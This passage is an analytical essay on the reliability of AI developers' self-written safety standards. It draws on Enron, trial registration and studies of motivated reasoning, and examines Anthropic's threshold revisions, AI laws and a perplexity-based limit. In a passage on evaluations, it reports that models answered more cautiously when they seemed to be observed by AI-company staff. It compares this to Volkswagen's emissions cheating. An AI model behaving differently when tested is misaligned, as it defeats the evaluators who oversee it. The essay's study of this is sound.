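One of those rules concerned special-purpose entities, which are companies set up to hold particular assets or debts. Enron could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if outside investors had put in at least 3% of the entity's capital and stood to lose it. Because the threshold was precise, Enron's executives knew exactly how little outside money they needed. They built entities to meet the 3% test on paper, although Enron bore most of the risk.

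Investigators later had a definite test to apply because of the same threshold. In 1997 Enron created an entity called Chewco, which needed about $11.5 million of outside capital. In 2002 a committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, reported that $6.6 million in cash from an Enron partnership secured the loans behind that capital. So the outsiders were not really risking the capital themselves, and Chewco's debts belonged in Enron's accounts. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had not disclosed this arrangement to the auditors. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million, partly because of Chewco.

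Peer review did not help. American audit firms reviewed each other's quality controls at the time, and in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, its auditor, Andersen, announced that Deloitte had given it a clean report. Because the firms took turns reviewing each other, each had a reason to be lenient. Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

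Companies still pay their own auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which changed how factories' environmental auditors were chosen and paid, gives some idea of how much this matters. Companies can also delay a standard that none of them could change alone by acting together to put pressure on the people who write the rules. In 1994 the Financial Accounting Standards Board dropped a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense after business leaders complained to Congress. The board imposed the requirement ten years later.

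Enron may also be unusual in that someone caught the fraud, since by some estimates most corporate frauds go undetected. The case does show that investigators can establish misconduct fairly precisely once they have the documents, if there was a written rule for what the accounts should have contained.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers can go wrong in a different way, by building a paper around a measure that improved by luck. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure, it will appear beneficial on at least one of twenty unrelated measures about 40% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The researchers may sincerely believe that the measure they emphasize was the important one.

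Registration is meant to prevent this. Before the results are in, researchers enter the trial in a public register and name its primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trial results before and after the introduction of trial registration. They searched for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder, had supported between 1970 and 2012, and found 55. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

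None of the earlier trials were registered in advance, and all of the later ones were. The contrast is striking, but the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause. They doubt that the later drugs faced a harder test, since about 60% of trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

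The kind of outcome measured also changed, but this doesn't seem to account for the fall. Many of the earlier successes were on indirect measures such as blood pressure or the state of an artery, which a drug can improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards, by a rough count from the paper's list of trials.

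The best evidence for registration comes from the later group, where 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier 57%. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials across medicine. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found that the primary outcome significantly favoured the treatment in 33.

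Two records made the study possible. The institute gave Kaplan and Irvin full access to its trials, so they could start from all those it had funded, not just those published in journals. The public register showed which outcome each later trial had named in advance. For the earlier trials, they had to rely on the published papers, and 7 of those 30 papers did not specify a primary outcome.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

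The heart trials differ from one another in many ways besides registration. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) avoided that problem by comparing two accounts of the same trials.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on and state beforehand how it will analyse the data. It later submits the results and raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses. The FDA's process therefore combines a rule about methods with a peer check. Journals had neither in this form, and authors could decide what to submit and what to emphasise.

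Turner and colleagues searched journals for the results of 74 antidepressant trials that the FDA had reviewed, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had been published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 appeared with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The average effect was also about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's reviews, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31.

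In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had named to the FDA. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. Readers could not have known this from the article alone. Turner and colleagues note that none of the many statistical tests for selective reporting can reliably detect it from the published literature alone. Even with the FDA's files, they could not tell who was responsible. Companies may have withheld the bad results, or journal editors may have rejected them.

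For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues used paper copies of the FDA's reviews that other colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the FDA's website. The FDA had held the evidence of distortion for years, but while nobody compared it with the journal articles, doctors kept reading a version that made the drugs look better.

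Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately in journals, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and by almost nothing when the analysis included only the doses that the FDA had most clearly approved.

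By then registration had become a condition of publication. The main medical journals announced in 2004 that they would accept only trials registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required registration by law for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have caused much of it. The sample is also small. Five of the six unpublished trials in the newer group tested one drug, vilazodone, so one company's practices could shift the figures a good deal. Enforcement has also been poor. Some journals still publish trials that were registered late or not at all, and the government has left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

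### Trials that companies pay for

Registration and regulators' files have not removed the influence of money. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results in favour of the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

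The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assign patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which drug. So researchers can follow the method rules and still produce results that lean towards the sponsor. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, which no rule about assigning patients would prevent. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways in which sponsors may affect a study, from the framing of its question to "spin" in its conclusions. Lundh and colleagues found some sign of spin, since conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, but they rated the evidence on conclusions as low in quality.

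Kaplan and Irvin raise a possible innocent cause for part of the difference in results. Companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, while public funders pay for trials of treatments that doctors are uncertain about. This would not explain why the conclusions fit the results less well.

This comparison of sponsored and independent trials depended on the funding statements in journal articles. Among the heart trials Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, only 1 of the 30 from before 2000 disclosed the authors' financial ties to industry.

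In each of these cases, investigators found the bias by checking a claim against a record that the claim's author could not quietly revise. Turner and colleagues had the FDA's files. The Powers committee tested the bank documents behind Chewco against the 3% rule. None of these investigators had to prove what anyone had been thinking, and all but the Powers committee also had many cases to count.

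Doctors' everyday judgments get much less scrutiny than drug trials. Most patients never ask for a second opinion, and hospitals autopsy only a small share of the patients who die there, so a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. The claim that medicine has external standards is therefore mostly true of treatments but less true of individual physicians.

### How long the standards took

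Many of these standards followed a disaster. Before 1933, no federal law required most American companies to publish audited accounts. Congress introduced the requirement after the stock market crash of 1929, but auditors still did not have to check that a company's debtors existed. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler with reported assets of $87 million, had invented about $19 million of them, including $9 million owed by imaginary customers. Its auditors had followed normal practice. The next year the profession told its members to write to companies' customers and to watch companies count their stock, which is why the manufacturer's auditor in the example above writes to the retail chain. The Financial Accounting Standards Board dates from 1973, and regular inspection of auditors by an outside body began only after Enron collapsed.

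Drug regulation developed in much the same way. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to show that new drugs worked. The public register of trials opened in 2000, and in 2007 Congress made its use compulsory for a wide range of trials.

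By that measure frontier AI is very young. OpenAI dates from 2015, and developers' first policies on catastrophic risk appeared in 2023. An accountant in 1930 or a drug company in 1950 would not look especially good beside today's AI developers, so it may be unfair to blame the developers for lacking institutions that other fields took half a century or more to build. But even if accountants in 1930 were honest, investors had good reason to trust company accounts less than they do now, and someone who relies on a developer's risk report today is in a similar position.

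## Safety standards that AI developers set for themselves

Frontier AI developers wrote most of the safety standards they work under. According to Premise 2, no external standard settles what counts as safe enough. Whether a document could serve as such a standard depends on who wrote it, who can change it, how precise it is and who decides whether a company has complied.

The companies' own policies contain the actual thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union used such policies as a foundation for AI laws.

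### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Under the current version, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

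- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help.
- Automated research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

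The policy explains "twice the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing at twice the rate would make that gain in one year.

The arithmetic is exact but relies on inexact inputs. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, because it did use AI. Someone also has to choose how to measure overall capabilities, and the policy gives no probability for "plausible" or "likely". Enron's 3% rule was much easier to apply, because investigators could trace the outside investors' money through bank documents.

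Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times.

| Version | What would count as crossing the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The leading model's effective computing power grows as much in one year as it normally would in two | Average growth from 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 | Capabilities improve twice as fast, or models could replace the research staff | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
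| July 2026 | The same two routes | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate seen without such help |

The March 2025 version was the easiest for outsiders to check. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with algorithmic efficiency, had grown about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. In February 2026 Anthropic kept the historical baseline but stopped using effective computing power as the measure. It found that the new wording could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April it specified that it meant faster progress. It also replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

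The July change makes the threshold harder to reach. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools restored the old pace, then progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. That satisfies the first condition as worded in April but not as worded in July, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case the trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. It also changed "could lead to even greater acceleration" to "seems likely to lead", which raises the threshold further.

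The reasoning is sensible, and Anthropic published it along with an admission that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But it made the change a week before 15 July, the assessment date in its August risk report. The timing doesn't show a motive, since a company that sincerely wanted a better definition might have done the same, though an accounting firm in that position could not have rewritten the rule.

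Some revisions are stricter on the company. In February 2026 the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons referred to damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. The July version covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, although it also describes more narrowly how much expertise a model would have to supply.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports and also propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer decides how to interpret the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors. The company can therefore change the threshold on its own, although no single executive can.

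Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if a model has crossed the same threshold and the published report leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. People inside Anthropic's governance decide whether these two conditions are met. The trust can also request a review, and Anthropic can arrange one voluntarily, as it did with METR before it declared that the threshold had been crossed.

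### A threshold crossed by forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from a filing for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had rated Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in that model's system card, but called the assessment uncertain.

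As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But the filing omits the forecasts behind the verdict, including which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when. Others applying the same wording put the crossing earlier. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence.

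This was an uncomfortable answer for Anthropic to give, so it counts against the idea that a company will always read a loose standard in its own favour. The statement appeared in a document governed by US securities law, which makes companies liable for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. An external standard written for share sales may have led to a disclosure that the safety policy had not.

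### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February rewrite separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Part of the reasoning, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that one executive thought it made no sense to make such commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

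Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the company's rewrite of its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, examines how far the company broke its promises and whether it had benefited from people acting on them.

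Karnofsky is right about the text, but if Anthropic was free to withdraw the promise when competition made it hard to keep, outsiders had less reason to rely on it from the start. The competitive pressure was also real, and a rule that bound every developer would have reduced it. Anthropic's own policy similarly suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

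### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, set two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model would reach the "high" level if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It would reach the "critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep that up for several months.

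Anthropic's threshold requires AI to double the pace of progress, while OpenAI's critical level requires a fivefold speed-up. If AI tripled the pace at both companies, Anthropic could declare that it had crossed its most serious research threshold while OpenAI truthfully reported that it had not. A reader comparing the two reports might conclude that OpenAI's models were less dangerous, much as investors had trouble comparing companies' profits before accounting rules defined the term.

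Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". One describes AI that has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Another describes AI that could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's version of the second test requires models that could replace its entire research staff but allows them to cost five times as much, so neither company's test is clearly stricter.

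At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. At Google, internal councils review the plans for a model that nears a threshold. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Laws and codes

Governments have begun to write rules of their own. The table compares the three most developed with the companies' policies.

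| Document | Who can change it | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own policies | The developer | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | EU authorities | The developer, who must justify it to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | The developer | The state attorney general |
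| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature | The developer | The state attorney general |

The EU code dates from July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but the code offers companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

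The code comes closest of the three to an external standard. It lists the risks that signatories must assess, including loss of control over a model. Signatories must divide each risk into measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. But each company defines its own levels and decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but has no figure of its own for comparison.

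California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers cannot change that definition, although Anthropic's policy uses the term in its "plain meaning" and leaves the legal definition to separate compliance documents.

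Under the California law, a developer's promises have some legal force, since the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer writes the promises itself and can weaken them, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise little, because a developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, while one that promised only three and ran them all has complied.

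New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would still have left the meaning of "unreasonable" to be decided case by case, but by a court independent of the developer. The governor signed the bill that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

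Premise 2 therefore needs a small correction. External standards now exist for what developers must document, publish and report, but none of them sets a maximum acceptable level of risk.

### A self-regulator for AI companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, CNN reported, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

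FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. The brokers pay for it, but federal law requires most of them to belong and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules, so a broker who dislikes a rule can't leave FINRA or rewrite the rule.

An AI body with those powers could set an external standard, since no member could change it alone. Without a public overseer and compulsory membership, it would be more like the peer reviews that audit firms gave each other before Enron collapsed. Three companies that all want to release models could agree on a test they all expect to pass.

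Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems that testers find. Without these, Bogen warned, the testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

The testers have no binding standard either. Krywko reports that nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves. Some evaluators have written voluntary conditions for their own work, known as AEF-1. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence under the bill. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. To block a model, the government would have to prove to a court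 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

Because evaluators need no licence, a developer could hire one whose competence nobody has checked and whom nobody can disqualify for bad work. American auditors have their competence checked and can be disqualified. Koppl's objection to licensing has some merit here, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and a demanding licence could leave even fewer. A public register with inspections would avoid most of that problem, since any competent group could join. Inspectors could remove groups whose work was poor.

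### Why the standard is hard to write

A legislature would have trouble writing a limit on risk that anyone could check. The manufacturer's auditor in the earlier example could look up what hundreds of late-paying customers had eventually paid. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. To rule out a 1% annual risk with the usual 95% confidence, a regulator would need about 300 years of records without a catastrophe. Ten developers could together provide these in 30 years, but only if all their models were equally risky throughout.

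Standards could instead refer to abilities, which are easier to test than the chance of disaster. But a test becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score. Suppose successive models solve 40, 95 and 98 of a test's 100 tasks. The third model may be slightly or much better than the second, and the test can't show which. A low score suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, at least if the model was trying. A near-perfect score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test to rule the danger out.

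By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, according to its system card. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom believed that the model could become a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that showing a model was below the threshold now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

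Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average. But when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer write this.

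Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The cars passed even though the standard was external and precise. Researchers exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring cars on the road. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo likewise wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect an observer. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anticipate problems that have yet to occur. The two cases also differ because Volkswagen's engineers wrote code deliberately, which investigators could then find, while a model can learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone having planned it.

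### The dispute over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

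Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ to the pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has two pieces, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. A model that predicted every piece with certainty would score 1, so lower is better.

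The measure has advantages as a standard. It has no maximum number of tasks for a model to solve, so it can still distinguish between models that solve nearly every task in ordinary tests. It also produces a number that outsiders can analyse. METR, for example, used OpenAI's published record on a closely related measure to calculate that OpenAI's models had improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

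Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at, say, breaking into computers, without making it any better at predicting text.

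A company that wanted to stay under the limit would try to make its model look less capable than it was, for example by leaving out of the training data any material that resembled the test passages, so that the model predicted them badly. Keeping the passages secret would make this harder, but two companies that each use private text can't compare their scores, and nobody else can repeat either measurement. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which outsiders don't have.

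Some of these faults look fixable if an outside body holds the test passages, runs every company's models on them and adds tests of practical skills. The result would still measure ability rather than aims, which could differ greatly between two models with the same perplexity. Someone would also have to choose the limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of that, because the choice of measure affects which of them would have to slow down first.

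### Would early standards freeze poor tests?

One argument for leaving developers in charge is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules, so an official standard would lock in bad ones. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its first policy, in 2023, specified tests, a three-month testing schedule and a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Within about a year, the company reported that the schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that it could not establish the sixfold margin with confidence using its methods. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better.

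The 2023 policy would also have required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate on their own. A year later, Anthropic decided that models reaching its original threshold for this ability did not need those safeguards. If a government had copied the 2023 policy into law, developers might have spent years guarding against the wrong thing.

But someone other than the company can change a standard. The Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced its rule on doubtful debts, and every company had to follow the old rule until then. Medical researchers commit themselves for even less time, since they name a primary outcome for one trial and can choose a better one for the next.

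A developer could do the same. Before training a model, it would register the tests it planned to run and the scores that would worry it. It would publish the results even if it had since lost faith in a test, in which case it would explain why it no longer trusted the test and register a better one for the next model. When it reworded a threshold, it would judge one generation of models by both versions. Anthropic, for example, would give a verdict under both the April and July wordings of its research threshold, so that readers could see whether the change had altered the answer.

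Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and no public standard-setter works that fast. An outside body would do better to start with rules that rarely need updating, such as which records a developer must keep, how it must define its terms and how much notice it must give before changing a threshold. Those rules would not settle how much risk is acceptable, but they would create a record of each change a developer made to its own thresholds.

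## How loose standards leave room for bias

According to Premise 3, interests sway judgment more where standards are loose. This is a reason to doubt that a developer will apply its own thresholds fairly, though it might. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested versions of the premise on students, auditors and finance officers. Their results mostly support it, but some are hard to reconcile with it.

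Each choice an assessor makes in getting from the raw evidence to a verdict can widen the range of conclusions they could defend, which is their room for bias. A policy that sets an exact limit on risk can still leave a lot of room if the assessor picks the tests, decides which results count, or chooses the words of the verdict. For example, an assessor who writes "unlikely" instead of a number can later claim to have meant 10% or 35%.

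### Kunda's limit on wishful thinking

People often reach the conclusions they want, but *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong opposing evidence often makes them abandon the conclusion they wanted.

Bias enters while people look for reasons. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures. Those memories may all be true, and together they make a respectable case. The student feels objective because they don't notice that the opposite hope would have brought other memories to mind.

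Some of the experiments in Kunda's review show both the bias and its limits. In one, researchers led students to believe that introverts do better academically. The students, who were mostly extraverts, then rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. Dunning and colleagues found that people's tendency to consider themselves above average was stronger for vague traits such as sensitivity, which people can define around their own strengths. The tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a specific definition. The participants presumably wanted to look good either way, but the definition made it harder to choose a standard that favored them.

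Psychologists argued for years over whether wishes contribute to optimistic predictions, since past experience can also justify them. A student who has usually done well has good grounds for expecting to do well again, and a safety team that has seen five models behave acceptably has some reason to expect it of the sixth. Experimenters can separate the effect of wishes from that of evidence by assigning people to sides at random, because a coin toss gives neither side better grounds for its view.

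### Lies, mistakes and selection

Suppose four assessors at a developer each put a model's chance of a serious failure at 2%, when most outside experts with the same evidence would say 8%. Ana believes the chance is 8% and is lying. Ben misread a table, and could just as easily have ended up with a figure that was too high. Chloe is an optimist who would say 2% about any company's model, and may have taken the job for that reason. Only Dev's estimate comes from motivated reasoning, because Dev would have said 8% if a rival had built the model but doesn't realize this.

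Penalties for false statements might deter Ana, a colleague who repeats the calculation would catch Ben's mistake, and a company could balance Chloe's optimism by hiring some pessimists. None of these measures would do much about Dev, who believes the estimate, made no mistake and has no unusual views about AI.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of bargaining experiments that ruled out selection by assigning roles at random. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000, and both participants in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. One then bargained for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a judge who had read the same material would award, with a small bonus for accuracy.

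Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen while people were reading and deciding which facts mattered. Safety staff at a developer are in a similar position to the first group, because they always know whose model they are reading about.

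Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which districts were comparable to their own, and the unions tended to pick ones that paid teachers more. "Comparable" is a loose standard, so both lists could be defensible. But the negotiators may have answered tactically, so the study is weaker evidence of sincere bias than the experiments. Stark and Milyavsky gave a simulated injury case to 468 students at twelve American law schools. They note that earlier research had found self-serving judgments of fairness among practising lawyers as well as students.

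In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people for both a public and a private answer so that they could separate bias from lying. They put 112 paid participants into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. All four read the same information. The agents first reported the company's value publicly, then gave the experimenters a private estimate. They earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

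The agents' private estimates were slanted too, even though an agent who had knowingly slanted the public estimate could have dropped the slant in private and collected three dollars. Moore and colleagues infer that the agents believed what they had said. The reward was small, so some agents may not have bothered to think again. Others may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had just said in public. A safety team that had published a reassuring rating for one model would face similar pressure when it rated the next.

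Conflicts of interest can compromise professionals' judgment while they remain largely unaware of it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. A professional's sincere denial of bias is therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased.

### What auditors do with vague wording

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an investor considering buying into it. The company's auditors approved its accounts in 29% of cases and the investor's auditors in 21%. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time.

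These auditors had reason to guard against bias. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after the firm collapsed, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They also rejected most of the accounts, whichever side they were on. But every problem in the experiment was ambiguous, so we can't tell from it whether clearer rules would have reduced the gap.

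*Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews several experiments that varied the clarity of the rules. Salterio and Koonce gave auditors a set of precedents for a disputed item. The auditors tended to make the client follow the precedents when they all agreed, but when they were mixed, the auditors tended to allow the more aggressive treatment that suited the client's management. Trompeter likewise found audit partners more willing to accept a flattering figure when the rule left the client's position arguable than when it clearly prohibited it.

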